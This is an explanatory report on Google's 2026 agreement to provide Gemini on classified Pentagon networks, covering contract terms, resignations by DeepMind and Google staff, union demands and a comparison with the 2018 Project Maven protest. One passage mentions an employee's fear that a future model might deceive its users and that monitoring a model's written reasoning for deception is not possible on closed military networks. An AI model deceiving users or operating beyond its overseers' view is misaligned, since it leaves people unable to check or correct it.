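On Monday 27 April, Google employees sent Pichai the letter asking him to refuse classified work. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that the signatories came from DeepMind and the cloud division. News of the signed contract broke that night. Turner read about it in a chat group at 11.45 p.m. Google confirmed the contract the next day.

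The Information obtained some of the contract's terms, which let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the main limit, which The Next Web quotes, both sides agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons (including target selection) "without appropriate human oversight and control".

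"Should not" is weaker than "must not", and legal experts told Nolan that the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The final phrase may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the sentence would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it.

Google gives up means of enforcing the limits in two other clauses. It has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. On X, Turner objected mainly to these two clauses and dismissed the rest as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

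The government has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals in classified work, but a filter that Google must loosen at the government's request cannot also be a check on the government. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own safeguards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract also seemed to include a guarantee about domestic surveillance that Google's did not, though unpublished clauses might undermine it.

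Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, and mentioned logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the maintenance of vehicle fleets. It also stressed that it was providing its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The terms gave Google no veto. In their defence, they put both sides' intentions on record, and the Pentagon had already refused to give Anthropic a veto.

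Turner thinks talk of API access is misleading because it suggests that requests pass through Google's data centres, where staff could look for misuse. He guesses that Google instead installs servers inside a closed military network. Some evidence supports him. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that in May 2025 Google announced approval to run equipment cut off from the internet for secret defence work, and said customers could use Gemini at the secret and top secret levels. It is not known whether the new agreement uses this equipment.

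Google still reviewed some military work on ethical grounds. In February, after an internal review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal on the day Google confirmed the classified agreement. Reviewers can judge a drone swarm because they know its purpose. Under an agreement for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon chooses the uses later and may keep them secret, so Google's reviewers have much less to examine.

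### Eight companies on 1 May

On Friday 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owned xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and says that having several suppliers will keep the department from depending on any one of them.

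Officials did not reveal what the contracts were worth or which models the Pentagon would install first (WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026)). In a letter to Pete Hegseth on 6 July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress had not received the terms either. Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same contract, whether any had obtained limits that the Pentagon had denied to Anthropic, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a public model.

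If every company received identical terms, Google may have had little room to negotiate. But if OpenAI kept the surveillance clause it won in March, Google accepted weaker terms than a competitor had already negotiated.

### Different reasons for leaving

Turner left because of the agreement and published his essay in July. At the time, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over it, René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security. Mayrhofer announced his departure in June and planned to stay until August, but he immediately stopped working on any AI systems that the agreement might cover.

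eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* quotes his explanation that he was a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare". He also accused management of quietly dropping its climate goals because AI used so much energy, and argued that the US government's idea of a lawful purpose had repeatedly broken international law (Business Today (2026)). Mayrhofer did not blame colleagues who stayed. As a tenured academic in Europe he did not need his Google salary, he wrote in a message quoted in *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), and many of them did.

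Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and left on 20 October.

Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori with the AI researchers who had resigned that year because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli armed forces. She did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her resignation letter, she also wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit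 society on balance, and that she thought racing to release AI agents in present conditions was a terrible idea.

Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said he was "incredibly ashamed" when the news broke in April, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in early October. Like Caitlin Kalinowski at OpenAI, he was concerned about governance. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified uses of AI, or for developing superintelligence safely.

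The BBC also spoke to other DeepMind workers who had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of the BBC's report, says these workers were particularly worried about how far the year's agreements had widened the Pentagon's use of AI. Liguori, who spoke despite contractual limits on criticising Google, told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Google replied that it reviews every public-sector contract against its usage policy and AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

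No single concession would have satisfied all of these people. Turner would have accepted some military work under binding rules. He thought that refusing all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred that limit to none. Binding rules would not have met Mayrhofer's objection to working for an army that fights offensive wars. Liguori wanted Google to stop work it was already doing for two governments, while Kirsch wanted oversight that no contract clause could provide by itself.

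Some of them worry about both present harm and future AI. Turner began his campaign after federal agents shot and killed two people in January and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies. He also feared that a future model might deceive its users. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Google's specialists cannot read that reasoning on a closed military network, and the armed forces may have nobody trained to do so.

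### The union's demands

In early May, DeepMind's British staff sought more permanent influence by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. This went further than the previous year's membership drive. The staff wanted Google to end the American and Israeli armed forces' use of its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

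Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who voted supported the request for union recognition. The result is weak evidence of opinion across the whole laboratory, because only union members could vote. Recognition would have covered about 1,000 people attached to the London office. The workers gave Google ten working days to agree or accept mediation before they would start a legal process to compel recognition.

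Google replied that the request was at a very early stage, that staff had not voted to unionise and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees". It did not address the demands about military work, and British law would not have required it to bargain over them even if it had recognised a union. The right to refuse such work would have been the easiest demand to grant because, like Microsoft's offer of transfers in 2018, it would not have changed what the company sold.

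The campaign's stronger threat was a "research strike", in which employees would stop working on important products such as Gemini. In 2018, nine Google engineers had similarly refused to build the "air gap" that the company needed for sensitive government work. Both tactics depended on withholding work that management could not quickly replace. But in 2026 Google already had the isolated equipment that classified customers require, so the strikers would have had to slow down Gemini itself, on which Google's civilian business also depended.

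### Why 2026 ended differently from 2018

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | About $15 million for Google over 18 months | Not disclosed; Google's 2025 Pentagon agreement had a $200 million ceiling and about $2 million committed |
| Rivals | Others were willing, and Palantir became the main contractor | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
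| Public pledge | None until the protest produced one | Google had removed it in February 2025 |
| Job market | Technology companies competed for engineers | Layoffs had weakened most staff, but not the leading researchers |
| Discipline | Staff organised openly on internal forums | Google had dismissed protesters in 2024 and closed many forums |
| Government retaliation | Officials criticised Google | The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
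| Largest protest letter | About one employee in 20 | About one employee in 200 |

The known sums do not explain the different result. Even if the Pentagon spent the whole $200 million in one year, that would be about 0.05 per cent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. Google may have hoped for larger contracts later, but it had the same hope in 2018, when it was preparing to bid for the $10 billion JEDI contract.

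The willingness of competitors to do the work only partly explains why the protest did not stop the contract. The 2018 staff letter had rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon would do the work. But by April 2026, two competitors had signed agreements for classified work on similar terms, so Google could present its own contract as normal. OpenAI had also drawn most of the public anger. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had "moved on".

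The job market and the treatment of protesters help explain why so few people signed. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had shut internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Some employees did not know about the April letter. Turner had to find potential supporters by noting who had put a heart on his messages in a DeepMind discussion channel. Other companies had become stricter too. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024, the day after he organised a vigil on its campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

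Much of this evidence comes from people who opposed the contracts, but the proportion of employees who signed fell a lot, even allowing for Alphabet's growth from 85,000 to nearly 200,000 employees. Fear may not be the only reason. Some staff may have come to accept military work since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as many investors did. No available survey of Google's employees distinguishes those who agreed with management from those who were afraid to speak or had never heard of the contract.

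The weaker job market did not affect Dean, whom any large AI company would have wanted to hire. Turner therefore thought Dean could stop the agreement by threatening to leave. There is no evidence that Dean made such a threat, so the idea remains untested. He did leave in August, on the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links the upheaval to DeepMind's difficulties developing its models. Turner praised Dean for honouring his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public showed he had left because of the Pentagon.

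Fear of the government probably made refusal less attractive. Google had watched the Pentagon threaten Anthropic's business with other customers. It also had antitrust cases to worry about, as Turner told senior colleagues in a memo. But no document or statement shows that fear decided the matter, and Google had been moving towards military work for more than a year. It dropped its pledge in February 2025 and signed its first agreement with the Pentagon's AI office that July, months before the government punished Anthropic. Fear of retaliation better explains why Google did not hold out for stronger terms than why it wanted the work.

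The best-supported explanation for the protest's failure is that Google's leaders no longer disagreed. In 2018 Pichai could side with the protesters and keep the support of DeepMind's leaders. By 2026 Hassabis had helped announce the end of the weapons pledge and was telling staff that Google needed to work with governments. He also argued that having a say in government decisions protected the public better than a governance board, which might fail in a crisis. Turner answered that Google's involvement had not produced a single binding limit in the contract. Among Google's top executives, only Dean had publicly taken Anthropic's side, and he is not known to have opposed Google's own agreement. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders were similarly united, had kept their contracts in 2018.
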